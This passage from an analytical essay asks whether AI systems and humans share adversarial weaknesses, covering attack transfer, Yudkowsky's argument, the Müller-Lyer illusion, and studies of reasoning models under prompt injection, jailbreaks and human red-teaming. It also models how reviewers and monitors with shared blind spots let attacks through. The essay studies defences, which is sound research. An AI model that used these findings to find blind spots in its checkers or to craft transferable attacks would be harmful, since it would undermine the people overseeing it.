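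The hypothesis also faces philosophical objections. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that it is neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences between representations to ignore. Almost any two networks can match on a small enough set of examples if researchers may stretch and combine dimensions freely, but networks of different sizes will generally fail to match if distances have to agree exactly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that similar internal structure might reflect chance correlations and doesn't by itself show that two models represent the same reality. Chance can't easily explain the agreement about neighbours, which survived the shuffling, but that agreement could still come from something other than reality. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that developers often aim for human-like systems and favour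 designs that suit the available hardware.

The part of the hypothesis that survived is the part relevant to shared exploits, because an altered input can mislead two networks whose internal coordinates are unrelated. Angell and colleagues found that transfer was reliable between language models with many neighbours in common, but sometimes strong and sometimes weak between those with low overlap. Their measure divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct entries on the two lists, so a score of 0.16 becomes $1.6/18.4$, or about 0.09. The limited convergence between image and language models therefore gives little reason to expect either strong or weak transfer.

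### Would converging on the truth remove shared errors?

If all capable minds ended up with a perfectly accurate model of the world, they would have no factual errors to share. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to make fewer false statements if their training data are varied and complete enough. For bias, they expect only that larger models will exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately.

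These predictions are compatible, because a model's errors have more than one source. Suppose a model's error on a question is $b + e_i$, where $b$ comes from the data and is the same for every model, and $e_i$ is that model's own independent contribution. The correlation between two models' errors is then

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

Suppose the error common to all the models has a variance of 1 and each model's own error has a variance of 4. The total variance is then 5, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.2. If better training reduces the common variance to 0.5 and the individual variance to 0.125, the total falls to 0.625 but the correlation rises to 0.8. Each model is much more accurate, but twenty of them are now equivalent to only 1.2 independent models, down from about four.

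Kohli's results contain a slight hint of this. Keeping only the most accurate model from each developer left seven models, equivalent to 1.93 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, up from 0.39 for the full set, but the increase depends on leaving out just two models.

Convergence can spread an exploit or remove it, depending on what the systems converge on. Networks that perfectly learned the statistics of SNLI, the sentence collection behind Wallace and colleagues' triggers, would also learn its writers' habits with certain words, so they would all be vulnerable to the same triggers. Networks could avoid this vulnerability by learning what the sentences mean. Varied data can help to separate meaning from habit, because a habit peculiar to one group of writers won't predict much in text by others. But if the same misleading pattern runs through all the available data,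 more training on that data will make more systems rely on the pattern.

An attacker may be able to exploit even a small remaining error by choosing inputs that rarely occur otherwise, such as the rings of stones that defeat KataGo.

### Many systems, every human-like mind, every possible mind

People who say that minds share exploits could mean any of three things. Write $E(e, m)$ for "exploit $e$ misleads mind $m$".

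- Many existing systems share some exploit. There is an $e$ for which $E(e,m)$ holds for many of the systems that people have built.
- Every human-like mind shares some exploit. There is an $e$ for which $E(e,m)$ holds for all $m$ in the set of human-like minds.
- Every possible mind shares some exploit. There is an $e$ for which $E(e,m)$ holds for all $m$ whatever.

In each case a single exploit has to work on all the minds in question. The claim that every mind has some exploit is different, because each exploit might work on only one mind. Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each brain may have its own adversarial weaknesses is a claim of this second kind. Transfer experiments can't test it, because an attack that works on only one mind doesn't transfer.

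The experiments show that some exploits work on many existing systems, at least within groups such as ImageNet classifiers or Go programs trained by self-play. They are far from showing that a single exploit works on every human-like mind. One exception would refute that claim, and the experiments on people mostly report averages, which can hide exceptions. Even susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer illusion may depend on growing up among rectangular buildings.

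Testing more minds narrows the room for exceptions only slowly. Suppose an attack works on all $n$ of the independent minds that someone tests. The largest share of immune minds that is still reasonably consistent with this result, $q$, satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05.$$

For twenty independent minds, $q$ is about 14 per cent, and if the twenty count as only three independent minds, it is about 63 per cent, so neither result comes close to supporting a claim about every mind. The second figure is rough because it treats the effective number as an ordinary count.

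### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that no argument would persuade every possible mind. He first points out that even among minds that a trillion bits or fewer can describe, a claim about all of them has around $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ chances to be false. The number of possible minds doesn't settle the matter by itself, since a statement that follows from the definition of a mind would be true of all of them.

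Yudkowsky's main argument starts from the premise that any mind that accepts an argument does so through some physical process. Suppose a particular transistor in the mind outputs +3 volts at the moment of acceptance. Someone could build a nearly identical mind with an extra mechanism that makes the output −3 volts at that moment, and this mind would not accept the argument. Yudkowsky thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine that every mind has a reasonable core that would overrule the machinery if it heard a good enough argument. He thinks minds consist only of machinery and have no such core.

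He gives a milder example with probabilities. Two minds see someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One concludes that the next ball has a 5/7 probability of being red, and the other concludes 2/7. Both follow the rules of probability, but they started with different assumptions about the barrel.

The same construction works for exploits. Take a mind $f$ that gives a wrong answer to the input $e$, and let $y$ be the right answer. Define a second mind by

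$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } x = e,\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second mind is the same as the first except that $e$ doesn't mislead it. If the exploit is a kind of input, such as any large ring of stones on a Go board, the second mind needs a list with a correct answer for every input of that kind. The list might be very long, but it is finite for a finite board, and the argument requires only that such a mind be possible.

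Yudkowsky concludes that for every argument, at least one possible mind rejects it. The version for exploits is that for every exploit, at least one possible mind resists it. Transfer results can't refute this claim, because they only show that more systems are vulnerable. Refuting it would require showing that some exploit works on every possible mind, but the construction describes how to make a resistant mind from any vulnerable one.

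Considering only capable minds doesn't help the claim about exploits, because it gives no reason to exclude the mind $f'$, which is right wherever $f$ is right and on one more input. It may help the claim about arguments. One could reply to Yudkowsky that his dissenting minds are too strange to matter, since a mind that rejected sound arguments about what is poisonous wouldn't last long. Perhaps, then, some arguments would persuade every mind that could function in the world.

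Yudkowsky allows that some sequence of arguments might persuade every neurologically intact human, though his only example is a joke. His argument therefore leaves open whether every human-like mind shares an exploit. It also allows that every mind might have its own exploit. An attacker could search $f'$ for a new one, as Tseng and colleagues did each time KataGo learned to resist their latest adversary.

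We also can't infer from it how often a resistant mind would arise in practice. Developers train minds on particular data with particular methods rather than choosing at random from everything a trillion bits can describe, and some exploits might work on nearly every mind that such training produces. Transfer experiments can estimate the share of these minds an exploit works on, provided they vary the data, the ancestry and the training method separately. Mopuri and Garg's test on networks trained on scenes came close to varying only the data.

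## Whether reflection removes a shared weakness

The resistant mind in that construction has the right answer to the exploit built into it. A reflective reasoner would have to find the answer itself, by examining one of its own judgements and noticing the error. People often manage this, but not always in time. Someone who realises on Thursday that Monday's caller was a fraudster may be able to explain the trick to others, but the money is gone. To resist the exploit, they would have had to become suspicious during the call.

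### Knowing that the lines are equal

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with fins that spread away from its ends looks longer than an equal line with fins that fold back over it, like arrowheads. People who measure the lines learn that they are equal, but one still looks longer.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor treated this persistence as evidence that vision works without access to what the rest of the mind knows. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Amir and Firestone quote in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (2025), said that to avoid ever being fooled again, a person must learn to distrust impressions of length whenever a line has fins. That requires recognising the pattern and remembering what one knows about it.

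This defence works only for patterns that the person can recognise. The illusion also appears when semicircles replace the fins, and even with nine dots and no lines. Someone who had learned to distrust arrowheads would have no reason to distrust the dots. Similarly, KataGo learned to handle one ring trap and then lost to another.

### Do people learn the illusion?

Nobody can make the Müller-Lyer illusion disappear by thinking about it, but years of experience might still affect whether people see it. McCauley and Henrich (2006) used this possibility to argue against Fodor in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability of the Visual Input System*. If they are right, training might still rid a mind of a weakness that reasoning can't remove.

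In a study from the 1960s, Marshall Segall and co-workers showed the Müller-Lyer figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 societies. American students saw a strong illusion, while San foragers in southern Africa barely saw one. Segall's group suggested that people learn the illusion from rectangular rooms and buildings, a view that Wiyatno and colleagues mention.

Amir and Firestone argue that this view is almost certainly false. Guppies raised in a tank with only gravel and plants learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When shown the illusion, they chose the line that looks longer to people. Pigeons, horses and lizards also show the illusion. So do blindfolded people who trace raised lines with a finger, about as strongly as people who see the lines. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* adds that children blind from birth are susceptible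 soon after surgery gives them sight.

The cross-cultural data are also inconsistent. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that two forest peoples of southern India, the Urális and Sholagas, experienced the illusion more strongly than the English did. If rectangular buildings were the cause, the English should have been more susceptible.

Culture may still affect other kinds of seeing. A preprint, *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, reports on the Coffer illusion, in which people can see rectangles or circles. Of the American and British participants, 97 per cent saw only rectangles or saw them first, while 96 per cent of Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia saw only circles or saw them first. Both shapes are in the picture, so neither group is making a mistake. Scientific American cautions that other researchers had not yet reviewed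 the work, and that attributing the difference to buildings would require more research.

The same article describes how the psychologist Michael Frank and his team compared people in the United States and China. They found no strong difference between the groups on another size illusion, but the groups did describe pictures differently. Frank says the tasks on which the groups differed tended to involve language and slow, effortful reasoning. If that holds more widely, people may differ less in how things look to them than in the habits they use to correct appearances.

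If Amir and Firestone are right, the Müller-Lyer illusion is a poor example of a weakness people acquire from their surroundings, but a better example of one shared by very different minds. People and guppies err in the same direction, and measuring the lines shows that both are wrong. The cause could be common ancestry or shared features of the world. Catherine Howe and Dale Purves scanned outdoor scenes with a laser and found that lines with spreading fins tended to come from physically longer objects, whether or not the scene contained buildings. Vision could have evolved long ago to reflect this regularity, though Amir and Firestone do not commit to this explanation.

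### Giving a language model more time

The closest thing to an experiment on reflection uses reasoning models, language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much reasoning two early OpenAI models did and measured how often attacks succeeded. The researchers did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

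| Task | What the attacker wanted | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and harder mathematics | A particular wrong answer | Attacks usually succeeded less, often falling towards zero |
| Following unambiguous rules | A broken rule | Attacks succeeded less |
| Answering from a web page with planted instructions | A chosen word | Success fell to zero in most settings |
| Naming what is in altered photographs | Any wrong label | Accuracy rose |
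| Harmful requests with 35 known jailbreaks | A harmful answer | Robustness rose |
| Harmful requests that the attacker could reword | Useful information | Little evidence of improvement |

In the arithmetic tests, the attacker controlled a block of text that the model had instructions to ignore. Zaremba and colleagues print one model's reasoning about 66 × 53, where the planted text was meant to elicit the answer 42. The reasoning raises 42 as a possible answer, then returns to the instruction to ignore the block and reaches the correct answer, 3,498. The problem was corrected before the final answer, just as people can use a ruler to correct their beliefs about the two lines.

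More reasoning did not always protect the model. When the attacker tried to make it output seven times the correct answer, the attack failed if the model did very little reasoning, because it couldn't complete the extra multiplication. A little more reasoning made the attack work, and a lot more made it fail again. So a reasoner can become more vulnerable as it gets better at following a misleading argument, before it becomes good enough to reject one.

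The photographs are the most relevant to transfer. Other researchers had altered them to mislead Google's chatbot Bard, and the alterations also misled OpenAI's GPT-4V 45 per cent of the time. A version of o1 that could process images identified more of the altered photographs correctly when it reasoned for longer. But it also did better on the unaltered ones, so some of the gain may come from better recognition rather than resistance to the attack.

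Forty human testers also tried to make one of the models break its rules while it was set to each of five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The researchers then tried successful prompts from each level on the other levels. These worked 36 per cent of the time against the lowest level and 19 per cent against the highest. More reasoning therefore made attacks harder to find and less likely to transfer, but the testers still collected 20 successful prompts for each level.

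### Where more reasoning did not help

In the last row of the table, it is again unclear what counts as an error. An attacker who could reword a harmful request soon obtained an answer that an automatic grader counted as a successful attack, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules. Rewording often removed the request's harmful purpose, so answering it no longer clearly broke a rule. In one example, the supposedly harmful answer mostly explained what plagiarism is.

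Reasoning can help a model apply a standard but doesn't provide the standard. The researchers compare the model to a judge. More time may help the judge apply a clear law correctly, but it can't close a loophole in the law. The model must also know the rule and distinguish its instructions from the other text it reads.

An attacker can also interfere with the reasoning. One attack got the smaller of the two models to reason less, which made it more vulnerable, though the larger model mostly resisted. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases where the model reasoned longest than in the median case. The researchers think that models can get stuck in unproductive loops. But harder cases might cause both the long reasoning and the errors, so this comparison doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

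*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, a later paper by Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), partly confirms these results. Smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when they reasoned for longer. But when an attacker could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made models less robust.

A simple calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose each step has a probability $p$ of containing something the model should not reveal, independently of the other steps. The chance that at least one of $n$ steps does so is

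$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in a thousand, the chance is about 10 per cent over 100 steps and 63 per cent over 1,000. The model can correct itself along the way, so the final answer may be safe, but a correction doesn't help if the attacker has already read the mistake.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, and that simple methods of adding it help greatly only when a model is robust enough to begin with. It attributes this to reasoning working better on attacked inputs when their components resemble the model's training data, as they can after adversarial training. This suggests that reflection amplifies an existing ability to interpret the input correctly. If an attack corrupts the information the reasoning starts from, a model that reasons for longer may just be reasoning carefully from a false premise.

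Defences also often fail once an attacker adapts to them, so success against today's attacks may not last.

### Replacing a faulty rule

A reasoner could remove a weakness completely by discovering a better rule, instead of checking each answer from the faulty rule. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an artificial problem by Justin Gilmer and co-authors that shows the difference. Every point lies on one of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, the inner with radius 1 and the outer with radius 1.3. A network must classify each point by which sphere it is on.

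The network's decision boundary was an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. It can be written as

$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 = 1,$$

with the network answering "inner" when the sum is below 1. To be right about every point, each $\alpha_i$ must lie between $1/1.3^2$, or about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million random ones, yet most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long.

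Random points rarely reveal these faults because they have a small component in every direction, so the sum is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$. If the average is 0.8, the network will nearly always get points on the inner sphere right. But if $\alpha_1$ is 1.2, an attacker can choose the point $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, which is on the inner sphere but has a sum of 1.2, so the network puts it on the outer one.

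As the essay observes, a person wouldn't need a million examples to notice that every point lies exactly 1 or 1.3 from the centre. Anyone who notices this can measure the distance and always be right, even when an attacker chooses the point. Reflection succeeds completely here because there is a short rule to find. Nobody has found such a rule for telling photographs of cats from those of dogs, let alone good arguments from bad ones.

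### Three reviewers with the same blind spot

Without a perfect rule, a careful reasoner can check an argument several times or ask others to check it. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of bad arguments. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that each reviewer still misses 10 per cent, but that 2 per cent of bad arguments get past every reviewer for a common reason. Each reviewer must then miss about 8.2 per cent of the remaining bad arguments, since $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.082 \approx 0.10$. With $n$ reviewers, the share that gets past all of them is

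$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.082^n.$$

For three reviewers this is about 2.05 per cent, some twenty times as much as when their mistakes were independent.

| Reviewers | Bad arguments missed, independent mistakes (%) | Bad arguments missed, 2% blind spot in common (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.05 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 2.00 |

The first extra reviewer still helps a lot, but no number of reviewers of the same kind can bring the figure below 2 per cent. If a fourth reviewer lacked the blind spot, missed 10 per cent of bad arguments both inside and outside it, and made mistakes independently of the others, the figure would fall from 2.05 to about 0.21 per cent.

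Adding reviewers also means that more good arguments are rejected. If each reviewer independently rejects 5 per cent of good arguments, and an argument needs everyone's approval, three reviewers reject 14 per cent and ten reject 40 per cent. Ten similar reviewers would therefore reject many more good arguments than three would, but hardly any more bad ones.

The 2 per cent matters more when an attacker is looking for it. An attacker who can try random bad arguments on a copy of the panel needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get one through if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but about 49 if they share the blind spot. In the second case, about 97 per cent of the arguments that get through do so because of the blind spot. Those arguments will also get past the next panel of similar reviewers, whereas one that got through by luck would probably fail.

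The calculation also applies to one person who thinks an argument over three times, but the blind spot is probably larger because all three checks use the same mind. Real panels can also have sizeable blind spots. All nine language models in Kohli's test were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, so the panel's error rate had a floor of about 5 per cent, even though nobody had chosen the questions to mislead the models.

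### Can an argument be an adversarial example?

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that people's values probably have weaknesses like those of machine-learning systems. He suggested that people may judge sensibly only within a small range of situations. An AI that sincerely tried to find out what people want could accidentally find those weaknesses while searching for things they approve of. It might also produce moral or philosophical arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

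Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the analogy is weaker than it looks because people can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they know. He expected people's quick judgements of value to go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations, but wasn't convinced that their careful reasoning would.

Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and discussion with well-meaning people. But he thought it could often be wrong in the short or medium run, and that only people especially good at it might eventually succeed. He also thought persuasive but wrong arguments were probably the equivalent of adversarial examples for explicit reasoning.

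Dai saw one safeguard in the way intuition and reasoning check each other. When a proof seems valid but its conclusion seems absurd, people feel confused, which gives them a reason to slow down even before they have found the mistake. The safeguard fails when intuition and reasoning err in the same direction, as they may when someone wants the conclusion to be true, or when someone is so confident in one that it overrides the other. In the calculation, intuition and reasoning correspond to two reviewers, and wishful thinking gives them a shared blind spot. Dai thought the safeguard might often be good enough against other people but would probably not withstand a much more powerful search.

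On balance, Shah agreed about persuasive but wrong arguments. But he noted that explicit reasoning has worked well in surroundings far from those in which people evolved, while adversarial examples make networks fail on inputs very close to their training data. The success of science and engineering is good evidence that reasoning doesn't fail whenever circumstances change. It is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because nobody chooses natural problems to exploit the people studying them. A network can also have an excellent record on ordinary inputs, as the two-spheres network did, and still have faults that an attacker can find.

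Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed that some inputs make people behave badly and that reasoning correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he thought the problem and its possible solutions differed considerably from those in machine-learning security. He supported work on institutions and technologies that would help people deliberate, but thought his own efforts were better directed elsewhere. The disagreement was mainly about how much the comparison with classifiers helps in dealing with human weaknesses.

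Dai also argued that attackers have an advantage. An attacker can test an argument by checking whether the person now believes it. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to measure that difference. Someone could refuse to hear any new arguments, but would then miss the good ones. People in Costello and colleagues' experiments had a milder version of this problem, because they discounted true and false claims about equally.

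It is harder to say what counts as an error in values, because perhaps a person's values can't be wrong about what that person values. Dai answers that values make sense only in familiar situations. Elsewhere, a person's judgments may be essentially random, and nobody should treat them as what the person really wants. This is plausible for a snap reaction to a bizarre choice, but less helpful when someone has changed their mind after long thought, because they would now reject their old judgment as the error.

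Time and discussion are most likely to correct a bad argument when they bring in something new, such as a fact, a failed prediction or a critic with a different background. Time alone can also weaken a belief, as it did in the persuasion experiments, but it may weaken true beliefs too. A group whose members all find the same argument compelling can discuss it for years without anyone raising the missing objection.

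### A reasoner that can redesign itself

Unlike people, a superhuman reasoner might be able to inspect its own internal workings, attack millions of copies of itself to find weaknesses, and retrain itself on the results. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) suggests that such a system might fix itself by repeated self-improvement, but allows that even superintelligent systems may never become robust. In that case they might constantly exploit one another, deter one another with the threat of retaliation, or agree to modify themselves so that they can't exploit each other.

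Experts disagree about how likely adversarial training is to remove such weaknesses. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky predicted that networks trained by current methods would keep odd flaws that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. The essay treats Gaziv and colleagues' experiment as a hint in Christiano's favour, since attacks on their robust networks also changed what people saw. Reznik and colleagues' later results weaken that hint, because robust networks' responses still differed from people's on many pictures. Nine rounds of attack and retraining also failed to remove KataGo's weaknesses, although neither result rules out success on a much larger scale.

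Even a reasoner with unlimited resources has to decide whether a redesign is an improvement. Suppose it tests each new version on a set of questions and marks the answers itself. If a flaw makes it answer one question wrongly, it will accept that wrong answer from a version that shares the flaw and reject the right answer from a version that doesn't. The procedure therefore selects against repairing the flaw. Adding copies of the reasoner as examiners doesn't help, because they would all mark that question the same way.

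The reasoner can avoid this by testing the new version against something outside itself. If KataGo judged its successors by its own estimates, it would give a lower rating to any version that correctly predicted the capture of a ring of stones it considered safe. Playing the game to the end would show which version was right. Measuring the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler provides the same kind of check, as does a formal proof for many questions in mathematics. In these cases, a reasoner can correct a flaw it can't detect directly if it tests the situations in which the flaw matters.

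Questions about values, and many in philosophy, have no final score to check answers against. People could judge the answers, but according to a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, human judgements of what is good may also have adversarial examples. People would then be useful for checking a machine's answers to the extent that their blind spots differ from the machine's. A machine that learned its values from human judgements might well share those blind spots.
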